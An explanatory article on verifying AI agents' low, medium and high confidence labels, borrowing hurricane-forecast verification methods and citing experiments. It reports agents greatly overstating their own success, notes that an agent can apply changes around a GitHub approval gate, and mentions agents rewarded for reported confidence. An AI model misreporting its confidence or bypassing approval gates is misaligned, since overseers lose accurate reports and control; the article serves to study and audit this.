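# Checking AI agents' low, medium and high confidence labels when few outcomes are known

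## What a confidence label is and what it means to verify one

A confidence label is a word, such as low, medium or high, that an AI agent attaches to a piece of its work to express how likely the work is to be right. Verifying the labels means comparing them with how the work turned out. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 changes to a company's software and marks 50 of them high, 30 medium and 20 low. The changes marked high go live without human review, and engineers review the rest. Some weeks later, somebody asks whether this arrangement is sensible, but the team knows for certain whether the change worked in only 30 of the 100 cases.

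| Label | Changes | Graded | Succeeded | Share of graded that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Medium | 30 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Low | 20 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 21 | 70% |

Success rates fall as the confidence label goes from high to low, which looks encouraging. But 38 of the 50 unreviewed changes have no known outcome, and one more failure among the 12 would lower the highest rate to 83%.

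### Where labels appear and what a gate does with them

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model system that breaks a goal into a plan, calls tools, retrieves documents and works through many steps in an environment, often alongside other agents. An early mistake carries into later steps, and the agent may have acted on it before anyone notices.

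GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers agents that sort incoming issues (bug reports and requests). According to *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*, the agent rates its confidence in each change to an issue as high, medium or low. By default, only high-confidence changes apply automatically, and the others wait as suggestions until a person accepts or declines them. A repository's owner can change this threshold. *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes settings that range from holding every change to applying every change unless the agent flags it as uncertain.

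A gate is a rule that decides, partly from the label, whether an agent may act without human review. An agent can bypass some gates. GitHub calls its approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can apply a change without proposing it first.

Confidence labels have no fixed meaning across products. Devin, a commercial coding agent, reads the tickets in a team's backlog and marks them green if it can handle them alone, yellow if it has questions and red if a human engineer should take them. A team can set a green label to start a second session that writes the code. Devin's label therefore comes before any work exists, while GitHub's comes with a finished proposal. Outside coding, the sample program in *Human routing and eval*, from the agent-building toolkit Agno, has a model read an invoice and label each field it extracts.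 The program sends the invoice to a person if any field is labeled low. An invoice total labeled medium therefore doesn't trigger review, whereas a change labeled medium waits for review under GitHub's default setting.

In *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, its guidance for cloud customers, AWS says that an agent's confidence is useful to a reviewer judging whether a recommendation is correct. AWS considers it less useful for deciding whether to permit a high-risk action, because the agent would not have proposed the action if it thought the action wrong. That reasoning seems hasty, since an agent can propose two actions and have much better grounds for one of them. An operator can also check whether the proposals the agent labels high succeed more often than those it labels medium. AWS's advice to add checks that do not depend on the agent is sound whether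 or not that reasoning is right.

### Outcomes, frequencies, calibration and resolution

An outcome is whether a task succeeded, judged by a criterion fixed in advance. For the coding agent, the criterion might be that the change passes its tests and nobody has to revert or repair it within 30 days. A graded outcome is one that somebody has determined. A band is all the tasks with the same label, and its observed frequency is the share of its graded tasks that succeeded. In the table above, the observed frequency of the high band is 92%.

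The base rate is the share of all tasks that succeed, whatever their label. Weighting each band's success rate by the total number of changes in that band gives an estimate of about 74%. The 70% in the bottom row covers only graded changes, and low-confidence changes are overrepresented among those because the team graded 40% of them and only 24% of the high-confidence ones.

Calibration is agreement between the probability a label stands for and how often the agent is right when it uses that label. Meteorologists call it reliability. The coding agent was right 92% of the time with high, 70% with medium and 38% with low, so it looks well calibrated if the operator takes the labels to mean 90%, 70% and 40%. If the operator takes high to mean 99%, the same results make the agent look worse calibrated.

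Resolution is how far the bands' observed frequencies differ from the base rate, and so how well the labels separate cases with different outcomes. If all three bands had come out at 74%, the labels would have had no resolution. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide from a World Meteorological Organization working group, notes that even wrong forecasts can have resolution, so long as different forecasts go with different outcomes.

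### How the two come apart

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, succeeds at 70, and labels every one medium, where medium means a 70% chance of success. Its labels are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the operator decide which work to accept. A gate that passes only work labeled high will pass nothing, and a gate that also passes work labeled medium will pass everything, including the 30 failures.

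The other agent uses all three words:

| Label | Tasks | Probability the label stands for | Succeeded | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 100% | 45 | 90% |
| Medium | 30 | 90% | 21 | 70% |
| Low | 20 | 70% | 4 | 20% |

Every probability here is too high. The agents in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also stated more confidence than their success rates supported. The labels would still be useful to reviewers, because a gate that passes only the high band lets through 5 failures in 50 tasks, while half of the 50 tasks it holds back are failures.

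The usual single measure of forecast quality is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} n_k (x_k - \bar{y}_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} n_k (\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

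Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $n_k$ the number in band $k$, $x_k$ the probability its label stands for, $\bar{y}_k$ its observed frequency and $\bar{y}$ the base rate. The first term is the calibration error, the second is the resolution, and the third depends only on the base rate.

For the agent that calls everything medium, calibration error and resolution are both zero, so the score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For the agent with three labels, the calibration error is 0.067 and the resolution is 0.070, so the score is 0.067 − 0.070 + 0.21 = 0.207. The scores are almost the same, though the first agent's labels are useless and the second agent's are good. If the operator reads the second agent's high as 90%, medium as 70% and low as 20% from now on, and the frequencies hold, the calibration error falls to zero and the score to 0.14. Reinterpreting "medium" can't lower the first agent's score.

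Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found this pattern in real data. They had a small open model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all of them reading comprehension, and compared several ways of scoring confidence in each answer. The model got 81% of the questions right. When they asked it to state its own confidence, both the calibration error (0.006) and the resolution (0.012) were tiny. The model used only eight distinct values, and no threshold on them selected a set of answers that was 90% correct. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state had a much larger calibration error (0.07) but also a higher resolution (0.064). Both methods had Brier scores within 0.01 of the score for always guessing the base rate.

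Rescaling then improved the classifier's Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, while the score for stated confidence stayed at 0.15. With the threshold set for 95% accuracy, the classifier passed 62% of the answers without review. Of the answers it held back, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% overall, so reviewers would have focused on the answers more likely to be wrong. These figures come from a two-billion-parameter model answering questions and shouldn't be applied to current agents, which do very different work, but the same calculations can be used with three labels.

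### What weather forecasters have to offer

Weather forecasters have long faced this problem. They issue the same kind of forecast every day and usually learn the outcome soon, and weather services keep public records of both. The US National Hurricane Center uses the words low, medium and high. W. E. Cooke wrote in 1906 that a forecaster's confidence or doubt "forms a very important part of the prediction" (quoted in lecture slides from CUSO, a network of Swiss universities), and Murphy (1998) reported in *The early history of probability forecasts* that some of the reasoning for putting numbers on uncertainty is older. Methods for verifying weather forecasts require only forecasts and outcomes, and JWGFVR recommends them for other fields too.

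People have argued about how to check forecasts since at least 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes how Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions, and with a base rate that low, the percentage correct is a poor measure of skill.

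Gilbert's objection discredited Finley's measure, but it did not show that the forecasts were worthless. A tornado occurred on 28 of the 100 occasions when Finley predicted one (28%), and on 23 of the other 2,703 (less than 1%). The forecasts therefore had a lot of resolution, even though nearly three in four tornado predictions were wrong. A software team can make a similar mistake to Finley's when the outcome it predicts is common rather than rare. If 90% of all its agent's changes succeed, a 90% success rate among the changes marked high is poor evidence for the labels.

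Confidence labels differ from weather forecasts in a way that affects every conclusion drawn from the counts. A forecast does not change whether it rains, but a gate that acts on the labels changes which tasks run and which ones people check. In the coding case, engineers read every medium and low change, so the operator has at least a reviewer's opinion on each. If the engineers repair a faulty change before it goes live, its success is partly due to them. Nobody reviews the high changes, so their failures come to light only if something breaks and somebody traces the fault back. As a result, the operator knows least about the changes labeled high.

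Labels on declined work are also hard to verify. When a reviewer rejects a suggestion that GitHub's gate has held, the change never takes effect, and the only evidence left is the reviewer's opinion that it would have been wrong. An agent can also have a stake in its own label, unlike a rain forecast. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) centres on a decision problem in which the agent earns a reward only if its action is approved, and approval depends on the confidence it reports.

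### What makes the audit hard

The most obvious difficulty is having few known outcomes. *AgenticPosesRanker* (2026) describes an agent that ranks the ways a small molecule might sit in a protein. Its developers checked its confidence labels on ten cases. The agent was right in two of the four cases it marked high, three of the four it marked medium, and neither of the two it marked medium-high. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the agent's high labels are less reliable than its medium ones. But ten cases are too few to tell whether the labels are bad or the results are due to chance, and the developers sensibly drew no conclusion about calibration.

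Some outcomes also become known late or never. A change that opens a security hole may look like a success for a year. Finley had a similar problem with his tornado forecasts. He conceded that reports from more than 800 stations were too sparse to cover his districts and were still incomplete when he published, so some of the "no tornado" forecasts he counted as correct may have been wrong because nobody reported the tornado.

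Confidence labels can also become less reliable when the work changes. Alves and Vermeersch applied their classifier, with the same threshold of 0.5, to six collections of questions it had not seen. The model answered 65% of these correctly, down from 81%, and the accuracy of the answers that passed the threshold fell from 95% to 88%. Part of that second drop comes from the lower base rate of correct answers, and part from scores that separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Their data do not show how much each contributed. An operator who moves a coding agent from one product to another should expect the same difficulty in telling these causes apart.

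Finally, a band can contain very different kinds of task. JWGFVR warns that pooling forecasts to get a bigger sample can mask variation and bias the result towards the most common conditions in the sample. Suppose an agent marks 50 changes high, and 39 of the 40 documentation edits succeed but only 6 of the 10 changes to database structure do. The band's overall success rate is 90%, which matches its label, but 40% of the database changes fail without anyone reviewing them.

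## How hurricane forecasters check their own low, medium and high

During the hurricane season, the US National Hurricane Center issues a Tropical Weather Outlook every six hours for the Atlantic and another for the eastern North Pacific. Each outlook lists areas of disturbed weather and gives the chance that each will become a tropical cyclone, a rotating storm such as a tropical depression, tropical storm or hurricane. Forecasters give this chance as a percentage and label it low, medium or high. The Center compares the forecasts with the outcomes after every season, and it has twice changed what the labels mean.

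### A trial on old forecasts

The outlook began as plain text, and readers had to judge the chance of a storm from its phrases. Two of the forecasters who wrote it, Daniel Brown and Jamie Rhome, tested whether three labels would work before the public saw any. They went back through the outlooks of 2005 and 2006 and gave each disturbance a label that matched the original wording. According to Weather Underground, a weather news site, "some slow development is possible" became medium, while a statement that a depression could form that night or the next day became high. They then looked up whether a cyclone had formed within 48 hours. Brown, Franklin and Rhome, in *Verification of the National Hurricane Center's Experimental Probabilistic Tropical Cyclone Genesis Forecasts*, give the results:

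| Label | Atlantic forecasts | Cyclone formed | Share | Eastern Pacific forecasts | Cyclone formed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 753 | 20 | 2.7% | 188 | 4 | 2.1% |
| Medium | 544 | 111 | 20.4% | 379 | 108 | 28.5% |
| High | 243 | 129 | 53.1% | 235 | 149 | 63.4% |

A forecast here means one disturbance in one outlook, so a disturbance that lasts for days adds many rows that are far from independent.

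The separation is large, but Brown and Rhome assigned the labels after both seasons had ended, when they could have known which disturbances became storms. The wording limited their choice of labels but still left room for judgment. An operator could run the same trial on an agent's old messages by turning phrases such as "this should work" into labels, preferably with somebody who hasn't seen the outcomes assigning them.

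### Probabilities in steps of ten

In 2007 the Center tested the idea in-house on live forecasts. For each disturbance, the forecaster on duty chose a probability that a storm would form, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, using experience, computer models, satellite estimates and other observations. In the Atlantic, storms formed slightly less often than forecast. For example, they formed in 24% of the cases given a 30% chance. In the eastern Pacific, storms formed nearly twice as often as forecast when the forecast was 30% or higher. Only five eastern Pacific forecasts of 40% or more were not followed by a storm.

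Brown and colleagues then grouped the probabilities into low (0–10%), medium (20–50%) and high (60–100%) bands. They tried a couple of groupings and kept the one that separated the bands most clearly. Moving the boundaries made little difference in the Atlantic but a lot in the eastern Pacific. Because they chose the grouping using the same 2007 forecasts they used to evaluate it, the 2007 results may make it look better than it is.

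The 2008 and 2009 seasons are a fairer test. The National Hurricane Center's *Verification 2009* gives combined totals for 2007 to 2009 at each probability, so the counts for 2008 and 2009 are those totals minus the 2007 counts. The percentages in the last column could be off by about one percentage point because the published ones are rounded.

| Label | Mean forecast, 2007 | Observed frequency, 2007 | Observed frequency, 2008–09 |
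|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic low | 5% | 3% of 389 | 5% of 596 |
| Atlantic medium | 28% | 18% of 263 | 31% of 311 |
| Atlantic high | 71% | 66% of 53 | 65% of 80 |
| Eastern Pacific low | 6% | 6% of 179 | 18% of 342 |
| Eastern Pacific medium | 26% | 47% of 162 | 42% of 319 |
| Eastern Pacific high | 70% | 90% of 29 | 80% of 85 |

The Atlantic labels continued to perform well. In the eastern Pacific, the gap between low and medium shrank from 41 percentage points to 24, and storms followed 18% of the low forecasts even though low meant a chance of 10% or less. Some of that is probably ordinary variation between seasons, but a decline would also be expected if the grouping had looked best in 2007 partly by luck. Operators who try several cut-offs for an agent's labels should test the one they choose on tasks graded after they choose it.

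In the medium rows for 2007, the eastern Pacific's observed rate of 47% falls within the label's range of 20–50%, while the Atlantic's 18% falls just below it. Yet the eastern Pacific rate is 21 points from the mean of the probabilities the forecasters gave, and the Atlantic rate is only 10 points away. The comparison with the mean is more informative, because a wide range can hide a large error. It is possible only because the forecasters wrote down a number for every disturbance.

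Brown and colleagues also checked whether a disturbance's label jumped back and forth between outlooks, which would have made the label hard to act on, and found few such cases. In the Atlantic, the average forecast probability for disturbances that became storms rose from 34% two days before formation to 68% twelve hours before. In the eastern Pacific, it rose only from 25% to 39%.

### Changing what the words mean

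The National Hurricane Center made its low, medium and high labels public in 2008, colored yellow, orange and red. For 2009 it adjusted the ranges after checking recent forecasts against outcomes, which moved forecasts of 20% from medium to low. The center's *Graphical Tropical Weather Outlook* (2009) combines the results for 2007 and 2008 under the new ranges. In the Atlantic, storms followed 6% of 916 low forecasts, 34% of 243 medium ones and 62% of 109 high ones. In the eastern Pacific, the figures were 19% of 540, 52% of 166 and 79% of 63.

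The Center had again set the ranges using the same forecasts it checked them against, so the 2009 season is a better guide. When that season's published table is regrouped by label, storms formed after 8% of low, 41% of medium and 80% of high forecasts in the Atlantic, and after 21%, 62% and 86% in the eastern Pacific. Higher labels had higher formation rates in both basins, but medium meant 30–50%, and the eastern Pacific rate for medium was well above that range.

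By then the National Hurricane Center had evidence that its forecasters could make finer distinctions than three labels allow. Over the three seasons, the observed frequency rose with almost every ten-point step in forecast probability. The Center decided to publish the percentages starting in 2010, and its *Verification 2010* describes the public forecasts as including both a percentage and a label.

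The labels changed again in 2015, this time because readers misunderstood them. Until then, a 30% chance counted as medium and a 60% chance as high. The National Weather Service's *Changes to the Tropical Weather Outlook Categories* (2015) says that 30% lies in the lowest third of the scale and 60% in the middle third, and that some users overestimated the danger when they heard that a system had become medium or high. The new ranges, still in use in the Center's 2025 report, are 0–30% for low, 40–60% for medium and 70–100% for high.

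According to the National Hurricane Center's *Update on NHC Products and Services for 2015* (2015), the original ranges reflected what forecasters could distinguish at the time, and better forecasts had since made the more natural ranges possible. The old percentages allow a partial check of that explanation. The next table groups the same 2007–09 forecasts by each set of definitions and shows the share that were followed by a storm, with the number of forecasts in parentheses.

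| Basin and definition | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2008 ranges | 4% (985) | 25% (574) | 65% (133) |
| Atlantic, 2009–14 ranges | 6% (1,260) | 36% (299) | 65% (133) |
| Atlantic, 2015 ranges | 9% (1,422) | 47% (194) | 71% (76) |
| Eastern Pacific, 2008 ranges | 14% (521) | 44% (481) | 82% (114) |
| Eastern Pacific, 2009–14 ranges | 19% (755) | 55% (247) | 82% (114) |
| Eastern Pacific, 2015 ranges | 22% (860) | 70% (188) | 81% (68) |

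The 2015 ranges would have worked in the Atlantic from the start, but not in the eastern Pacific. There, storms would have followed 70% of the forecasts marked medium, a label meant for 40–60%, and medium would have been hard to tell from high. So the National Hurricane Center's explanation is plausible for the eastern Pacific. It also fits the first season under the new ranges, when the 48-hour forecasts for that basin were well calibrated, according to the Center's *Verification 2015*.

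The table also shows that a label's record can change even when the forecasts don't. The observed frequency of "medium" in the Atlantic nearly doubles between the first row and the third, though the forecasts and storms are the same. If a software operator rewrites the instructions that tell an agent when to use each label, results from before and after the change shouldn't be counted together unless the operator has a more precise record of the earlier forecasts, such as a probability for each.

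### The reliability diagram and the 2025 season

The Center presents its results in a reliability diagram. The horizontal axis shows the forecast probability, and the vertical axis shows how often the event followed. Points lie on the diagonal when the two match. A point above the diagonal means the event happened more often than forecast, which forecasters call a low bias or under-forecasting. A flat line would mean the forecasts had no resolution, because the event happened equally often whatever the forecast probability.

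With three labels, the diagram has only three points. Each point's horizontal position is the probability its label stands for, so drawing the diagram for an agent requires first assigning each label a probability.

A second line on the Center's diagrams shows the share of forecasts made at each probability, which meteorologists call the refinement distribution. The line peaks near the base rate if forecasters stay close to it, and at the ends if they often choose values near 0 or 100%. Verification 2009 describes the first pattern as low confidence and the second as high confidence, and places the Center's forecasters in between. The line also shows which probabilities were used in only a few forecasts. In 2007, for example, storms followed only 15% of the 50% forecasts for the Atlantic, a much worse match than at nearby probabilities. Brown and colleagues cautioned that there were relatively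 few such forecasts. Over three seasons the figure was 43%, from 60 forecasts.

Even a whole season can be misleading. The Atlantic forecasts had no systematic bias in 2011, but Weather Underground reports that in 2012 storms formed after half of the 30% forecasts. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Verification 2020*, Atlantic storms in 2020 formed more often than forecast at most probability levels.

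The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* for the 2025 season (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives each season's results alongside results pooled over three years. It covers 664 Atlantic and 721 eastern Pacific forecasts. Forecasters now give one probability for the next 48 hours and another for the next seven days (168 hours), and the report checks each separately.

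| Forecasts | 2025 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 48 hours | Well calibrated, slight low bias at 70–90% | Well calibrated |
| Atlantic, 168 hours | Low bias at 10–30%, better calibrated above | Low bias at most probabilities |
| Eastern Pacific, 48 hours | Well calibrated | Fairly well calibrated, subtle low bias at 30–80% |
| Eastern Pacific, 168 hours | Low bias at 10–80% | Low bias, most noticeable at 10–70% |

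Pooling three years of forecasts changed which biases were visible. The slight bias in the Atlantic's high 48-hour forecasts does not stand out in the pooled results, although the National Hurricane Center's *Verification 2024* also found a low bias there. In the eastern Pacific, the pooled results show a small 48-hour bias that the 2025 summary does not mention. Pooling helps only if the forecasts meant the same thing throughout. The Center extended its longer outlook from five days to seven in 2023, so a three-year pool of seven-day forecasts could not have started before then.

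Underestimating a probability has different consequences for storms and for agents. If storms form more often than forecast, people on the coast get too little warning, but if an agent's work succeeds more often than its labels imply, the operator mainly wastes reviewers' time. For an agent that acts without review, the dangerous error is work labeled high confidence that succeeds less often than the label implies, which appears as a point below the diagonal in the high band.

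### Splitting the score

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives Murphy's three-part split of the Brier score by scoring three sets of forecasts on the same outcomes. Let $p$ be the forecasts as issued. Let $q$ be the same forecasts after somebody has replaced each with the observed frequency of its band, and let $r$ be a forecast of the base rate every time. If $B$ is the Brier score, then

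$$B(p) = [B(p)-B(q)] - [B(r)-B(q)] + B(r)$$

This is always true because the added terms cancel. The first bracket is the calibration error, which is how much the forecaster loses by attaching the wrong numbers to the bands. The second is the resolution, which is how much the forecaster gains by using correctly numbered bands instead of only the base rate. Meteorologists call the last term uncertainty.

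In the reliability diagram, the calibration error is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, with each point weighted by its number of forecasts. Resolution is calculated the same way, but with distances measured to a horizontal line at the base rate.

The 2007 table contains everything needed, if each label stands for the mean of the probabilities behind it. (This leaves out how the forecasts vary within a band.) The calibration error for the Atlantic is

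$$\frac{389(0.05-0.03)^2 + 263(0.28-0.18)^2 + 53(0.71-0.66)^2}{705} = 0.004$$

The medium band accounts for 90% of it. The other terms follow in the same way:

| | Atlantic | Eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 13% | 31% |
| Calibration error | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| Resolution | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| Uncertainty | 0.116 | 0.212 |
| Brier score | 0.092 | 0.166 |

The eastern Pacific labels were much worse calibrated but had more than twice the resolution. Their Brier score was worse (0.166 against 0.092) mainly because the chance of a storm there was closer to 50%, which makes any forecast harder. Comparing the two scores is therefore little help in judging which forecasters did better.

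When the forecasts are grouped into three bands, the Center's skill seems no lower in the eastern Pacific than in the Atlantic, although Brown and colleagues concluded that it was. Compared with always forecasting the base rate, the labels improved the Brier score by 20% in the Atlantic and 22% in the eastern Pacific, even though the probabilities attached to them were wrong. With the right probabilities, the improvements would have been 24% and 32%.

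The eastern Pacific's advantage did not last. In 2008 and 2009, resolution under the same ranges was about 0.039 in the eastern Pacific and 0.033 in the Atlantic, but the Atlantic labels did better relative to the uncertainty term. The 2007 figures are therefore weak evidence that eastern Pacific forecasters were better at telling disturbances apart.

Resolution can also come mostly from a few forecasts. In the Atlantic in 2007, the 53 high forecasts out of 705 supplied three quarters of it. Some resolution may also come from knowing the time of season rather than from skill in reading the weather, if storms are more common at some times than others. Siegert advises comparing forecasts with a more demanding reference than the base rate where outcomes follow such patterns. An operator might check whether an agent's labels give any information about outcomes beyond what the type of task already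 gives.

The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note in a guide that assigning new probabilities to the labels can repair calibration but not resolution. For the eastern Pacific in 2007, treating medium as 47% and high as 90% would have lowered the Brier score from 0.166 to 0.143.

Those corrections use one season's outcomes, which nobody knew in advance. If the Center had applied them to the next two seasons, the calibration error would have fallen only from about 0.011 to 0.008, because low forecasts came true far more often than in 2007 and high ones less often.

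By the same arithmetic, replacing the previous ranges with the 2015 ones lowers resolution on the 2007–09 forecasts from 0.033 to 0.029 in the Atlantic and from 0.048 to 0.046 in the eastern Pacific. That loss seems reasonable in exchange for words that people understand, particularly as the percentage appears beside them.

### Practices that carry over

The Center's most useful habit is keeping a more precise number behind each label. This let it redraw the ranges twice without losing its history, and it allows checks like the ones above years later. An operator can ask an agent for a probability along with the label and store both, even if the gate uses only the label. The number can be worth keeping even if it isn't well calibrated. The eastern Pacific forecasts were not well calibrated, but they still showed where the boundaries between bands worked badly.

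The Center also fixes in advance what counts as the event. After a storm ends, the Center uses all available data to reconstruct it in a "best track". A storm forms at the first point where the best track classes it as a tropical cyclone, and a 48-hour forecast comes true only if that point falls within 48 hours of the outlook's nominal time. In August 2007, one forecaster gave a 0% chance to the disturbance that became Erin. The storm formed about 147 hours later, so the forecast was right under the 48-hour rule but would have been wrong under a seven-day rule.

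The Center makes the forecasts and also decides when a storm formed, and some of the same people do both. This overlap is less worth copying than the rest of the arrangement. Reconstructing the storm later from fuller data reduces the risk of favorable grading, but an operator can go further by keeping the agent out of the grading and hiding its confidence label from the grader.

Publishing every year makes it harder to forget a bad season. The National Hurricane Center's archive (2025) holds annual verification reports back to 1968, though formation forecasts were added much later. The center warns that procedures have changed over that time. For example, the annual reports left out tropical depressions until 2001, and a later review raised Hurricane Andrew of 1992 from category 4 to category 5. An operator who changes what counts as success should likewise regrade the old tasks or start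 a new count.

Reporting an error publicly doesn't by itself correct it. The low bias in the Pacific persisted "even though we know about it", according to slides written after the 2009 season by HFIP, the US program to improve hurricane forecasts.

Finally, the Center shows how many forecasts lie behind each frequency. Its early tables print the counts. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) explains that the diagrams for 2025 give the total number of forecasts and the share at each probability, so a reader can calculate the counts. The 2007–09 table for the Atlantic, for example, shows that forecasts of 100% came true every time, but also that there was only one such forecast.

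## What experiments show about agents' confidence in their own work

In experiments, AI agents succeed far less often than they predict, and the gap is often more than 30 percentage points. By comparison, the National Hurricane Center's worst-calibrated label in 2007 was off by 21 points in the other direction, as storms formed more often than the forecasters expected. An auditor who hasn't yet counted any outcomes should expect similar overconfidence from the agents being checked. Agents also vary a lot in how well their confidence separates work that succeeds from work that fails.

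Researchers measure these two properties separately. For calibration, they mostly use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins, find the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The calibration term of the Brier score squares the gaps before averaging them, so an agent that is 20 points too confident in every bin has an ECE of 0.20 but a calibration term of 0.04.

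The experiments measure ranking with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so an agent that halves all its estimates keeps the same AUROC. AUROC is close to resolution, but labels that run backwards, with failures more common among the high ones, have resolution and an AUROC below 0.5.

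### How much agents overestimate their success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark where the average task requires changing 107 lines across four files. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct. This agent could explore the code but couldn't see the test results.

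*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models anyone can download) on 646 hard questions, most of which needed long web searches. Each model tried every question eight times and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. The researchers dropped 13 that somebody had already solved or that had faulty statements. Over the next three weeks, the model settled nine of the other 87, with computer-checked proofs.

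| Work and model | Mean confidence | Succeeded | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software changes, GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Software changes, Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Software changes, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Research questions, five open-weight models | 65% | 31% | 0.85 |
| Conjectures, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

The first four rows show confidence after the work and the last shows confidence before it.

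The agents' software estimates were less accurate as probabilities than always predicting each model's average success rate. The agents' Brier scores were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36 (lower is better), while always predicting the average would have scored about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

Many operators will see a smaller gap than these experiments found, for two reasons. The tasks were hard, which left more room for overconfidence, whereas an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can't be more than 10 points overconfident on average. ChatGPT also chose its own conjectures, and a model that picks problems because they look solvable will tend to pick some whose difficulty it underestimated. The same selection can happen in deployment if a gate passes only work labeled high confidence.

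Difficulty also mattered in two other experiments. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

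On easy work, overconfidence can disappear or turn into underconfidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz on reading charts. Claude Fable 5 got 97% right with a mean confidence of 89%, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% right with a mean confidence of 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was as confident as GPT-5.6 Sol but got only 84% right.

Sánchez also had agents answer 41 questions using a folder of financial documents. When the folder also contained irrelevant files, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 89% to 78% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 83% to 79%. According to Sánchez, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. An audit of the grading found that some of the paper's conclusions depended on the automatic grader, so the small differences it reports between models mean little.

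GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 are among the newest models with results of this kind, but both now have successors. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are several versions behind. The exact gaps between their confidence and their success rates are a poor guide to a current agent, although newer models are still overconfident on hard tasks.

### How well confidence separates successes from failures

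The conjecture experiment shows how badly calibrated forecasts can still help someone choose:

| Forecast | Conjectures | Settled | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

A forecast of 80% greatly overstated the chance of success. Still, 4 of the 17 conjectures with a forecast of at least 75% were settled, compared with 5 of the other 70. The AUROC of 0.71 is uncertain because there were only nine successes. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.9 by a standard approximation, and some of the nine successes shared a method of proof, which weakens the evidence further.

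Ranking was much worse for the software changes. The interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so its estimates may have been no better than chance. The research agents reached 0.85, possibly because they had seen their whole search when they stated their final confidence, whereas the software reviewers saw a finished change and couldn't test it. The difference between research and programming doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, because three of the research models also did 89 command-line tasks and reached 0.79 to 0.87 at the end.

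Even when confidence ranks answers well, a cut-off can let many wrong ones through. Rejecting every research answer with a final confidence below 90% would have caught 76% of the wrong answers, and 88% of the rejected answers would have been wrong. But about 62% of all the answers were wrong, so these averages imply that roughly a third of the answers at 90% or above were wrong too.

### Before, during and after the work

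Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before the work began, when the estimating agent could read the task and the code but not run anything. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish one task from another. The other two models were about as overconfident as they were after the work. All three ranked tasks slightly better beforehand, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The models also worked on the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate experiments would be.

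A reviewer may become overconfident when a change looks plausible. In one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After reading the finished change, the reviewing agent estimated an 82% chance that it was correct, but the change failed.

When agents estimated their chance of success during the work, their estimates became better calibrated but no better at ranking successes above failures. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 27% of tasks, and its mean confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters. Its AUROC, which measures that ranking, fell from 0.62 to 0.52 because confidence dropped on successful tasks as well as failing ones.

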